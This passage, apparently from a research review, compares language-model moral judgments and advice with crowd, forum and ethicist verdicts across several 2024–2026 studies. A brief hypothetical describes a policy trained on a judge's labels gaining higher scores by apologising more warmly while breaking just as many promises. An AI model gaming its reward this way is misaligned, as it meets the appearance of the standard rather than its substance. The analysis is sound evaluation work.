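|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: always give the majority verdict | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Rule: say "acceptable" exactly half the time | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| GPT models | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Panel of models | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Either rule would score 0.25, the same as the GPT models' average, even though the second rule ignores the dilemma. The average alone is therefore weak evidence of moral understanding.

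The decline on contested cases doesn't show that models reason worse about hard cases than about easy ones. The majority rule also does worse as people disagree more, and its 0.45 in the most contested fifth is worse than any figure Russo and colleagues report for that fifth. Sampling noise, which is largest near an even split, also contributes to the decline.

The models' verdicts are too lopsided to represent the commenters. If people split exactly evenly, a Δ of 0.34 means the model's verdicts split about 84 to 16 on average. Outside the most contested fifth of cases, the GPT models did slightly worse than the majority rule, so where people mostly agreed, the models must sometimes have taken the minority side or given mixed verdicts.

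In the preprint, Russo and colleagues add that the models' dominant verdict on the most contested dilemmas was usually "acceptable". It is unclear whether this default also matched the majority verdict across the dataset, because the preprint reports that 63% of verdicts cleared the narrator and 27% blamed them, while the published version reverses the figures.

### A narrower set of values, and an attempt to widen it

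Each verdict came with a short rationale, and Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in these rationales into 60 types. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2% of theirs. Nine values appeared on both lists. The main difference was how heavily the models relied on them. Autonomy, for example, made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

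Part of this gap probably exists because 32 commenters bring different lives and vocabularies to a dilemma, while 32 samples from a model are closer to one person answering repeatedly. A fairer test of a single judge might compare the model with one commenter's rationales across many dilemmas. But for a developer who wants one model to stand in for a whole group of raters, the comparison with the group is more relevant.

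Russo and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the spread of human verdicts. They calculated how often people cite each value on a given topic, such as family or work, and for each verdict drew a random profile of values from those frequencies. They prompted the model to judge the dilemma by that profile, so its priorities varied across verdicts on the same dilemma.

The average Δ fell from 0.22 for the panel to 0.08 with steering, and on contested dilemmas it fell from 0.31 to 0.05. The 0.05 is suspiciously low, because even if a model's chance of saying "acceptable" exactly equalled the commenters' share, 32 independent samples would miss that share by about 0.07 on average near an even split. Russo and colleagues ran the method with ten random seeds in one analysis, and pooling such runs would reduce the noise, but they don't say they pooled runs to get the 0.05. Their result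 on 300 new dilemmas, a fall from 0.24 to 0.11, is easier to believe.

Steering therefore seems to work, but the variety in the verdicts comes from the human value frequencies, so the result doesn't show that an unsteered model can predict which dilemmas will divide people.

### Advice to leave a partner

*Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026), a study of relationship advice, appears to have found the opposite pattern. It compared four small or cheap models with commenters on 11,565 posts from another Reddit forum, and the gap between models and people was widest where people agreed most.

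The study measured how strongly a response leaned towards ending the relationship. It counted "leave" words such as "break up" and "walk away", and "stay" words such as "forgive" and "couples therapy", then divided the "leave" count by the total. For the human response, it used the top-voted comment that met a minimum length. It classed 153 posts as high-consensus because at least 70% of their qualifying comments leaned towards leaving. Many of these posts described controlling behaviour or infidelity.

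In one example, a husband monitored his wife's phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment called this controlling and told her to plan her exit. GPT-4.1-nano suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

The gap in leave ratios grew from 0.17 to 0.30 as the consensus threshold rose from 50% to 70%, and reached 0.34 at 80% and 90%. Van Nuenen argues that there is a ceiling on how directive models' advice gets, however clear the situation is, but the ratios for individual models suggest a milder effect.

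| | All posts | High-consensus posts |
|---|---|---|
| Top-voted comment | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Average of the four models | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Gap | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Models' ratio as a share of the comment's | 51% | 53% |

The models' leave ratio rose by half on the high-consensus posts, so their advice did respond to the situation. It stayed at about half the human level in both columns, and a constant proportion produces a wider gap whenever the human figure is higher. (The gaps here are larger than the published series, which may use a different baseline. At the 70% threshold, the published 0.30 equals the gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the model closest to the commenters.)

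Van Nuenen counted only agreement on leaving as consensus, so raising the threshold selects posts on which commenters use more "leave" words. Posts on which nearly everyone said to stay and work things out don't count as high-consensus, though the models might have matched people well on them. The word counts are also crude. "Communicate" is a "stay" word, so advice to leave and to communicate only through a lawyer would score 0.5. In a check on 50 pairs of responses, however, two coders always agreed on which response leaned more towards leaving when both saw a clear difference.

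### How both patterns can hold

Russo and colleagues asked models for a one-word verdict on what someone had done, while van Nuenen gave the model a post with no instructions and examined the advice it wrote. A model could call the husband's behaviour unacceptable 32 times out of 32 and still suggest counselling every time. It would then agree with a unanimous forum about his behaviour but not about what the wife should do.

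Van Nuenen has some direct evidence of this separation. When asked to classify the problem, all four models chose a label describing harm on 891 posts. Their average leave ratio on those posts was 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the commenters. On posts where no model chose a harm label, the models' ratio was 0.28, so recognising harm went with only a modest change in their advice.

The measures also detect different faults. Δ penalises a model for being one-sided, especially when people are divided, while the leave ratio penalises it for being mild, especially when people are emphatic. A model that gives firm verdicts but cautious advice would therefore do badly on contested cases in the first study and on clear cases in the second.

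Cautious advice isn't necessarily worse. Commenters hear one side of the story and can't check whether leaving is safe or affordable. Forum users also reward bluntness with votes, and van Nuenen treats the forum as a baseline for comparison rather than a standard of good advice. But a woman whose husband times her shopping may be worse off if she follows advice to talk it over with him. When the models were prompted to respond like forum commenters, the gap between models and commenters in recommending exit shrank by 38%, so at least part of the models' caution is a default style rather than an inability to give blunter advice.

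Neither study asked a model to judge between two responses. A model judge with the same leaning as these advisers might prefer the counselling response to the exit plan, and it would then disagree with people most on the cases people find clearest. This risk is plausible, but a tester would have to measure it directly.

### How far people agree on everyday dilemmas

Forum votes and forum culture might exaggerate how much people agree or disagree. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) gives another estimate from a small, separate group of raters. Three annotators chose between two actions in each of 100 everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, a teacher sees a close friend, also a teacher, bullying students, and must report the friend or stay silent.

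Each pair of the three annotators agreed on 65% to 68% of the dilemmas, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.32. After the annotators read what would go wrong under each option, kappa rose to 0.36. These rates imply that all three agreed on only about half the dilemmas, and that reading the consequences raised this share by about three percentage points. The disagreement therefore doesn't seem to come mainly from different guesses about what would happen.

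The same annotators disagreed about what ought to be done but agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.92) on which option was better for the person described, such as the bullying teacher. They were therefore able to read the dilemmas carefully.

Agreement is much higher on some other moral questions. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), human annotators reached a kappa of 0.755 on items from an established ethics benchmark. The same judge's agreement rate on "moral questions" can thus vary widely depending on which questions are used.

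The 14 models that Shafiei and colleagues tested matched the human majority on 62% to 88% of the everyday dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched it on 79% when both the model and the annotators saw only the dilemma. Based on how often the annotators agreed with each other, a fourth person from the same pool would match the majority of the first three on roughly 66% to 71%. A current model is therefore probably closer to the majority on these dilemmas than an ordinary rater is, which fits the majority-like behaviour in the Moral Dilemma Dataset. The estimate is rough because it is based on 100 items and three annotators.

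### What happens when a compromise is available

Some of the disagreement on two-option dilemmas may arise because people dislike both options. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* with 307 dilemmas, half adapted from film plots and half about situations an AI system might face. They added two options to each dilemma. One was a compromise that kept something from both sides, and the other reframed the problem, for example by bringing in someone the original options ignored. Five people and 15 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, chose among the four options.

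People's majority choices and the models' choices each went to a new option instead of one of the original pair in about 60% of cases. These similar overall rates hide a large difference. People wrote the new options for some dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the rest.

| Share choosing one of the two new options | Written by people | Written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 60% | 62% |
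| Average of 15 models | 41% | 82% |

The models chose the new compromise options less often than people did when a person had written them, and more often when GPT-5 had. The two differences cancelled out in the average. The two columns contain different dilemmas, so this doesn't prove that the models favour model-written text. But people's choices barely differed between the columns, so it is unlikely that one set of compromises was simply much better.

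Choi and colleagues report stronger agreement between people and models on the new options than on the original ones. When most people chose a new option, the models also chose one 65% to 69% of the time. When most people chose an original option, the models did so about 50% of the time. Most of that difference arises because the models chose new options more often overall. A model that picked a new option 60% of the time without reading the dilemma would score 60% on the first kind of case and 40% on the second. The models beat those scores by five to nine points on the first kind and about ten on the second. Kappa for the choice between new and original options, calculated from the published averages, is only about 0.14 to 0.19.

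The instructions also changed the result. The main prompt told models to consider whether an option was ethical, feasible and likely to resolve the conflict, and the last criterion seems to encourage compromise. Claude Opus 4.5 chose a new option 66% of the time with this prompt and 53% with a neutral one. All 12 models in this test chose new options less often with the neutral prompt.

An even split between two options can therefore mean that people hold opposing views, or that most of them would accept a third course. The Moral Dilemma Dataset probably contains more splits of the first kind, because judging what someone has already done leaves less room for compromise than deciding what to do next. Commenters on its forum can also say that everyone or no one was at fault, or that they need more information, but 98.6% of comments gave one of the two main verdicts.

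### The split, the majority or neither

Suppose 55% of people prefer one response and 45% prefer the other. A judge could report that split, name the majority's choice or decline to pick. The best output depends on what the developer will do with it.

A majority verdict is enough when someone must make a single decision and has agreed to follow the majority, as a website might when deciding whether to remove a comment. It is a poor training label because it makes a 55–45 case look the same as a unanimous one. The formula that reward models use converts a 55% preference into a score lead of 0.2 points and a 95% preference into a lead of 2.9. A judge that reports the split preserves the difference between such cases.

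However, a reward model trained on splits between raters won't produce a policy that reproduces them. Reinforcement learning favours the higher-scoring response even if its lead is small. In the standard version, training multiplies the policy's odds of giving one response rather than another by e raised to the score difference divided by the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a weight of 0.1, a lead of 0.2 would turn even odds into about 88 to 12. A developer who wants the trained model to acknowledge disagreement has to reward responses that do so.

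Responses that present several perspectives may not be very popular. Russo and colleagues had a model combine several value profiles into one answer and asked 100 people to compare it with an ordinary answer on five dilemmas each. People rated the combined answer as better at reflecting several perspectives (4.46 versus 4.11 out of 7), but preferred it only 51.6% of the time. The paper reports this preference as statistically significant, though 258 wins in 500 comparisons is well within the range of chance. A judge that matched these people's overall preferences would do little to reward a policy for presenting both sides.

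Declining to pick makes sense when a crucial fact is missing or both options are bad. Some evidence suggests that models can decline selectively. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) let models answer "Unknown/Hard to Say" to questions about court opinions, and they were less certain on the questions that divided three human annotators. For most models, this answer also accounted for the largest share of disagreements with people. Testers should therefore check how often a judge declines at each consensus level. A judge that also declines on clear cases would repeat the problem in the relationship-advice study.

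For most purposes, the split among human raters is the most useful thing to ask for, because a developer can derive the majority verdict from it but not the other way around. The judge's probability can substitute for the split only if someone has checked it against human verdicts. A probability of 0.55 might be a prediction that people will divide almost evenly, or it might reflect uncertainty about which side they will agree on. These cases need different handling, and a developer can distinguish them only with several human verdicts on the same item.

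## Model moral judgments beside those of lay people and ethicists

Several human verdicts on a case show how people split, but not whether any of them thought about it carefully. A developer may therefore want to compare a model's judgments with those of professional ethicists.

A tester can evaluate a model's moral judgment in three ways. If a mother wants to read her son's messages, the tester could check whether the model and an ethicist agree on whether she may. The tester could instead have the ethicist and the model each write her some advice, and ask other people which is better. Or the tester could check whether the model's reasoning covers what a good answer should consider, such as the boy's age and what prompted her worry.

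The ethicist's judgment is the reference only when a study checks whether the model reaches the same verdict. When other people compare the model's advice with the ethicist's, both are being rated and the raters' opinion is the reference. A study that scores the reasoning can give full marks to two answers that reach opposite conclusions. Most of the evidence below concerns models that write moral advice or explanations. Judging these is a different skill, so the evidence bears only indirectly on language-model judges.

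### Six models, lay people and philosophers

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) had people compare answers on five parts of moral reasoning: finding the morally relevant features of a situation, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching a clear overall judgment, and noticing what further information would help. They presented the paper, *Discerning What Matters*, at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

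In the first experiment, six models and 22 crowd workers answered questions about 12 short cases from earlier research. Another 590 crowd workers compared pairs of answers on each of the five parts. The second experiment used 12 new cases. The researchers removed morally loaded wording from these and placed the relevant features among irrelevant details. Twelve professional philosophers and a new group of 22 lay people answered them, and 586 crowd workers compared the answers.

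Kilov and colleagues analysed the choices with the same formula that reward models use, so their results can be converted into the chance that a rater prefers a model's answer to a lay person's. The table lists the models that differed significantly from lay people. All six models are now old.

| | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Finding relevant features | GPT-4o 58%, o1 56%, DeepSeek V3 54%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 53% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 45%, DeepSeek V3 47% |
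| Weighing them | GPT-4o 57%, o1 56%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 54% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 42%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 46% |
| Giving reasons | GPT-4o 54% | None |
| Reaching a judgment | Llama 3.3 55% | None |
| Noticing missing information | DeepSeek V3 55%, Llama 3.3 55%, GPT-4o 54%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 54% | Gemini 1.5 Flash did better |

On the published cases, models beat lay people in 13 of 30 comparisons and never did significantly worse. On the new cases, they did significantly worse in five comparisons. Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard test cases make models look better than they are, because whoever wrote the case has already picked out what matters.

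The reversal is clear for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as lay people on the new cases. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen the published cases in training, so the reversal may have occurred because the new cases were unfamiliar rather than because the models struggled with irrelevant detail. The two experiments also had different lay authors, and the raters came mostly from North America in the first and from the United Kingdom in the second.

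The researchers compared each model's first answer to a case with the strongest of several answers from lay people. This favored the lay people, so the results understate how well the models did against a typical lay answer.

The philosophers did no better than lay people on any part, even though the researchers also chose the best of three philosophers' answers to each case. Perhaps philosophers have no advantage on everyday cases, or perhaps the crowd workers couldn't recognise it. Agreement among the crowd workers was modest. On average, 72% to 73% of them sided with the majority on a given comparison. Roughly nine to twelve workers judged each comparison, and if they had chosen at random, an average of 61% to 64% would have sided with the majority.

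### When lay people rate an ethicist

In a 2025 study, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and considered GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful. Nuance was the only quality on which the ratings did not differ significantly. Scientific American reports that Dillion and colleagues, in the preprint, credited language models with human-level expertise in moral reasoning "in some respects".

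The ratings show that people preferred GPT-4o's advice, but they don't show that the advice was right. If lay people could reliably recognise the better answer to a hard ethical question, there would be little reason to consult an ethicist. Raters may also favour advice that fits what they already believe, so a columnist who correctly tells a reader that she is in the wrong could be rated lower for it. Kilov and colleagues make a similar point with mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

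Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns in Dillion's study. To make the comparison harder for the model, they tested GPT-4 on 20 dilemmas that appeared in the column after GPT-4's release, and gave it one of Appiah's replies to imitate so that style would matter less. Their raters included academics and clergy with expertise in ethical decisions.

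When raters chose the more useful advice without knowing who wrote it, lay people picked GPT-4's 59.6% of the time, business students 51.3% and the experts 55.5%. But only 11 experts made these choices, and the 95% interval for their preference runs from about 34% to 75%, which is consistent with a clear preference for either source. Raters were also judging which advice was more useful, which is different from judging which was right.

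### Whether people can tell who wrote it

A Moral Turing Test measures whether people can distinguish a machine's moral discourse from a person's. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short explanations of why an act was or wasn't wrong. One explanation in each pair came from GPT-4, and the other was among the best that 68 undergraduates had written.

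Before they knew that a machine was involved, participants agreed more with GPT-4's explanations and judged their author more virtuous, fair and trustworthy, though not more compassionate. Only seven people guessed that a machine had written any of the explanations. When the researchers then revealed this and asked participants to identify the machine's explanation in each pair, four in five got more than half of the pairs right.

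In at least one pair, the verdict can't explain the preference, because the student and GPT-4 both condemned a man who robbed a passerby at gunpoint. The student wrote that he had hurt an innocent person, while GPT-4 cited the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributes GPT-4's higher ratings to style.

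In *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024), 230 participants judged whether answers came from GPT-3.5 or a human. They were right 64% of the time for one version of the model and 71% for another. When the researchers shortened the first version's answers and added typing errors, accuracy fell below 60%, but the difference in how much people agreed with human and machine answers didn't change significantly. Length and typos therefore don't seem to explain which answers people agreed with, although vocabulary and tone still might.

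Participants also agreed less with any answer they believed a machine had written. This belief may make people disagree, or people may attribute answers they dislike to a machine. However, in dilemmas where participants would have to harm someone directly, such as by pushing a person off a bridge to save five others, they agreed more with the answers the machine had actually written.

Meincke and colleagues separated these possibilities by randomly assigning who saw the labels. People who read both pieces of advice without labels chose GPT-4's 53.7% of the time, while those who saw labels chose it 46.8% of the time. The advice was identical, so the label alone lowered the model's share by about seven percentage points and changed which adviser was chosen more often.

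Testers should therefore hide the source, but removing the label may not be enough if raters can guess the source from the wording. Hardly anyone in Aharoni's study suspected a machine without being prompted, but that was a few years ago, and people are probably more alert to machine-written text now.

### Ranking a model among human annotators

A judge's work is more like labelling texts than writing advice. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick label tweets, news passages and Reddit comments for five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The models, all since superseded, had to detect whether a text expressed any of these concerns, not judge whether anyone had acted wrongly.

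People had already labelled these texts and often disagreed. Instead of treating the majority label as correct, Skorski and Landowska estimated how reliable each annotator was and how likely each label was to be true. For a text with several labels,

P(true label is k) ∝ πₖ × Πⱼ θⱼ(yⱼ | k).

Here πₖ is the share of texts whose true label is k, and θⱼ(yⱼ | k) is the probability that annotator j gives the label yⱼ to such a text. Multiplying these probabilities across annotators gives more influence to those whose labels are more informative.

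Suppose 30% of texts express concern about care. A sensitive annotator marks 90% of these, while a cautious one marks 45%, and each wrongly marks 5% of the rest. If the sensitive annotator says yes and the cautious one says no, a majority vote is tied. The formula compares 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.55 for "yes" with 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.95 for "no", which makes "yes" about 82% likely, because the cautious annotator misses most cases and their "no" is therefore weak evidence.

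The method assumes that each text has one true label, which any recorded label may get wrong, and it treats disagreement as annotator error. This is easier to accept when judging whether a tweet expresses concern about fairness than when judging which eulogy response is better.

Skorski and Landowska report that the models typically ranked among the top 25% of annotators. On average, the models missed 19.4% of the texts that expressed a concern, while people missed 52.7%. The models raised more false alarms, on 16.1% of the texts that did not express the concern, compared with 10.1% for people. An independent expert reviewed a selection of posts where the models had found much more moral content than people had, and agreed with the models on most of them.

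The rankings probably overstate the models' performance, because Skorski and Landowska added each model to the pool of annotators before estimating the true labels, so a model's own labels helped set the standard for scoring it. The news passages had only about 1.3 human labels each, so a model that labelled them all supplied over 40% of the labels. The Reddit comments had more labels each, but only six annotators to rank the models against. The tweets are the best test, with 23 trained annotators and nearly four human labels each. On these the models ranked between the 63rd and 100th percentiles for the five concerns, which still suggests they are competent at this task.

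### Criteria written by philosophers

Experts can also write grading criteria instead of giving verdicts. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. In some dilemmas an AI system advises a person, and in others it must act itself. Each criterion covers a single point and has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed the criteria for each dilemma.

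The criteria fall under five headings: identifying the relevant considerations, reasoning clearly, explaining how the considerations bear on each other, helping to resolve the dilemma, and avoiding harmful advice. To check that the criteria didn't favour one side, experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets scored almost the same on average, at 0.53 and 0.55.

A language-model judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, so the scores depend on how accurately it does this. Two experts independently checked responses to 100 dilemmas and agreed with a kappa of 0.75. The best judge, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, had a macro-F1 of 77.5% against one expert's labels. F1 combines the share of the judge's "met" labels that matched the expert's with the share of the expert's "met" labels that the judge also gave. Macro-F1 averages this score with the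 same score for "not met".

Macro-F1 and kappa are on different scales, but if the judge and expert mark the same number of criteria as met, kappa is twice the macro-F1, minus one. A macro-F1 of 77.5% then corresponds to a kappa of 0.55, well below the 0.75 between experts. This comparison slightly understates the judge's agreement with experts, because the benchmark reports the judge's lowest score across five subsets of the data. The benchmark's main tests use gpt-oss-120b because it scored 76.3% at about an eightieth of the cost.

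*MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026), a summary from the data company Scale AI, reports that models met over 80% of the criteria on avoiding harm but fewer than half of those on how considerations interact. It concludes that models have learned to follow safety rules without learning to reason well. But part of the gap may arise simply because a response can avoid harmful advice by leaving things out, while it must spell out a trade-off to get credit for handling it.

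Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the benchmark underrates models in this way. (Lazar also co-wrote the study by Kilov and colleagues.) Zhu and Lazar asked models to write criteria for each case, as the experts had done. The lists from three frontier models covered 84% to 89% of the experts' content on 100 cases, while the same models' ordinary answers scored 68% to 72%.

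However, four small models covered 81% to 86% of the considerations, and Llama 3.1 8B did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either listing considerations is easy, or the judge that matched the lists was lenient. Either way, the result does not show that models weigh the considerations well.

By Zhu and Lazar's count, 44% of the expert lists broke the benchmark's requirement that criteria be general. Rewriting those lists to comply raised models' scores by 18.4 points on average. How closely a model appears to match expert reasoning can therefore depend heavily on how the experts worded their criteria.

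### Whether ethicists should be the reference

There are sensible reasons to think ethicists' judgments could make better training labels than crowd workers' judgments. Ethicists can spend an hour on a case that a crowd worker settles in a minute, and they are used to checking a verdict against verdicts on similar cases. Practice with hard cases should also help them notice less obvious considerations.

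But the evidence for such an advantage is weak. The philosophers in the study by Kilov and colleagues didn't outperform lay people, at least as judged by lay people. The experts' kappa of 0.75 on MoReBench shows that they apply written criteria consistently, not that they reach consistent verdicts. Practice in arguing may also make people better at defending what they already believe. A developer could get some of the benefit without experts by giving ordinary raters more time and showing them where their verdicts conflict.

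The obvious objection is that ethicists disagree. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* illustrates this with MedEthEx, an early system that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. The ethicist rated how strongly each option engaged four duties, including justice and respect for autonomy, and said which option was right. The system searched for a rule that fit all the verdicts. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it would predict what one ethicist would advise. Medical ethicists disagree about principles and ethical frameworks as well as cases, so the system's advice depends largely on which ethicist trains it.

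Expert-written criteria partly address this problem. Two ethicists who disagree about whether the mother may read the messages can still agree that an answer should address her son's privacy and any danger he is in. But someone still has to decide how much each point counts. For MoReBench, one expert and a reviewer usually decided this. They came from a group in which over half were from the United States and nearly three-quarters were men.

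Ethicists also have no mandate from the people a chatbot's answers affect. The mother and her son didn't choose them, and expertise in ethics doesn't by itself give anyone the authority to settle how the two should live together. This is a reason to limit ethicists to identifying what an answer should consider, and to give the people affected a say in how much each consideration matters. The two jobs can't be fully separated, because leaving a consideration off the list gives it a weight of zero. The lack of a mandate isn't a reason to prefer crowd workers or forum commenters, since they don't have one either.

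## Matching verdicts that rest on different reasons

Two people may both say that a mother shouldn't read her son's messages, one because the boy is entitled to privacy and the other because she promised not to look. An agreement rate counts a language-model judge and a human rater as matching when they give the same verdict for different reasons, even if those reasons would lead them to opposite verdicts on the next case.

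### A study that recorded reasons

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon and colleagues took 500 short scenarios from ETHICS, an established benchmark of moral judgment, with 100 from each of five domains: everyday wrongdoing, duties and excuses, justice, overall welfare, and character. Three annotators from a pool of five, all with a broadly Central European background, judged each scenario, as did seven models, including the then-frontier Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2.

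In three of the domains, annotators and models also picked reasons from a list. If they judged an everyday action wrong, they chose one or more of ten principles, such as harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect. For duties, they classified the excuse as irrelevant, morally wrong, morally right or a case of impossibility, and could add principles from the same list. For justice, they gave one main reason, such as that the person deserved the treatment.

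The three frontier models matched the annotators' majority verdict on 88.3% to 88.9% of items, and two annotators agreed on 88.1%. Agreement on reasons was lower. The study measured the overlap between two lists of principles as the number of principles both parties ticked divided by the number either ticked. If one party ticks harm and respect and the other harm and truthfulness, the overlap is 1/3.

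| | Two annotators | Two frontier models | An annotator and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongdoing, principles (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Duties, principles (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Duties, type of excuse (agreement rate) | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Justice, main reason (agreement rate) | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

In one of the duty items, someone claims they don't have to pay cash at a toll booth because they stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant, since stealing a car has no bearing on whether the driver owes the toll, whereas every model marked it as morally wrong.

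This item is weak evidence by itself because the excuse is irrelevant and the theft is wrong, but the form allowed only one answer. Stronger evidence comes from an item in which someone says they needn't walk the dog soon because they walked him yesterday. All three annotators called the excuse irrelevant, while several models called it morally wrong, although it mentions nothing like a theft.

### What the figures support

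Machidon and colleagues conclude that models can agree with people's verdicts without sharing their moral grounds. The overlap figures alone are weak evidence for this, because people's reasons also differ from each other's. On everyday wrongdoing, an annotator's reasons overlapped with a model's by 0.350 and with another annotator's by only 0.420. Some of this small gap may come from the four weaker open models included in the first figure, or from disagreement about the verdict itself, since the study doesn't restrict that figure to items on which the two verdicts matched.

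The overall share of each reason is better evidence, because the two groups' shares would be similar if models differed from people only as people differ from each other. The shares were not similar on duties. Annotators' most common classification was "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the frontier models' was "morally wrong" (57.0%). Annotators cited promise-keeping more than any other principle on these items (26.9%), and models cited it much less. The difference was smaller on everyday wrongdoing. Both groups cited harm most often, but frontier models cited respect more often than annotators did (25.7% against 18.4%).

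A high agreement rate also didn't guarantee a human-like mix of reasons. Claude and Gemini matched the majority about equally often, but Gemini's mix of reasons was substantially further from the annotators'. But in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, the judges whose explanations pointed to the human verdict more often also tended to cover more of the human reasoning (rank correlation 0.83).

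The comparison of verdicts needs care too. The study reports a kappa of about 0.85 between each frontier model and the majority, and 0.755 among annotators, which seems to favour the models. But solving the formula for kappa for the agreement expected by chance gives

pₑ = (pₒ − κ) / (1 − κ),

which is about 0.22 for the models and 0.51 for the annotators. On a question with two answers, two parties with similar label frequencies will agree by chance at least half the time. The models' kappa therefore probably comes from pooling the different answer labels of all five domains. With the annotators' chance level, it would be about 0.76 or 0.77, almost the same as theirs.

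The majority verdict is also easier to match than a single annotator's. Given how often annotators agreed with each other, a fourth person from the same pool would match the majority of the first three on between 88% and 93% of items. The frontier models are at the bottom of that range, so they did about as well as an ordinary annotator or slightly worse.

### How alike the models are

The most distinctive result may be how similar the models' reasons were. On everyday wrongdoing, the reasons given by frontier models from three developers overlapped more with each other (0.687) than annotators' reasons did (0.420). This fits the narrower range of values that Russo and colleagues found in models' rationales.

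Legal questions show a similar pattern. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and 500 people about 25 quantities that the law leaves to judgment, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. The models' answers broadly tracked people's but varied less, and models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three language-model judges scoring legal reasoning agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.41, while chance-corrected agreement among the human annotators was between 0.09 and 0.14.

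Similarity weakens the case for using a panel of judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The effective number of independent judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. An error is any departure from the reference label. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, ρ was 0.56 on 400 general comparisons, so the three judges were equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. On 300 safety comparisons, ρ was 0.60 and the effective number was again about 1.4. The majority vote matched the reference label on 68% of the safety comparisons, compared with 71% for the average single judge.

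Using models from several developers didn't help much. On the general comparisons, the errors of frontier judges from different developers were about as correlated (0.42) as those of three Gemini models (0.40). Adding five small open models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was still less accurate than the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar loss of accuracy on questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

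On safety comparisons, some of the shared "errors" may be a defensible view of harm that the reference label doesn't reflect. Even so, a unanimous panel would be only slightly stronger evidence than one judge's verdict. Overlapping training data and similar training methods are plausible causes of the shared errors, but Hossain and colleagues didn't identify a cause. However, *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found, in a small sample, that models from different developers give systematically different weights to moral concerns such as loyalty.

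### Why grounds matter on new cases

In an invented example, Nadia promises to drive her brother to a hospital appointment. That morning she cancels with a curt text and goes to the beach. A human rater labels this wrong because she broke a promise, and a language-model judge labels it wrong because the text was disrespectful. The table shows what happens if each verdict depends only on the reason given.

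| | Person | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia promised, then cancels curtly | Wrong | Wrong |
| Nadia promised, then cancels with a warm apology | Wrong | Acceptable |
| Nadia never promised, and refuses curtly | Acceptable | Wrong |

Suppose a test set of 100 cases has 50 of the first kind, 40 in which someone politely keeps a promise, and ten divided between the second and third kinds. The judge will agree with the person on 90% of the set and disagree on the ten cases where their reasons lead to different verdicts. If half the cases in a later set are of those two kinds, agreement will fall to 50%, although the judge hasn't changed. A policy trained on the judge's verdicts could also get higher scores by apologising more warmly while breaking just as many promises.

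Different reasons don't always lead to different verdicts. One person may condemn a mugging because it frightens the victim, and another because it violates the victim's rights. Nearly every mugging does both, so their verdicts will rarely differ. The difference between judging by promise-keeping and judging by respect is more worrying, because people often break promises politely, and the two standards can then lead to opposite verdicts.

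### Stated reasons and actual ones

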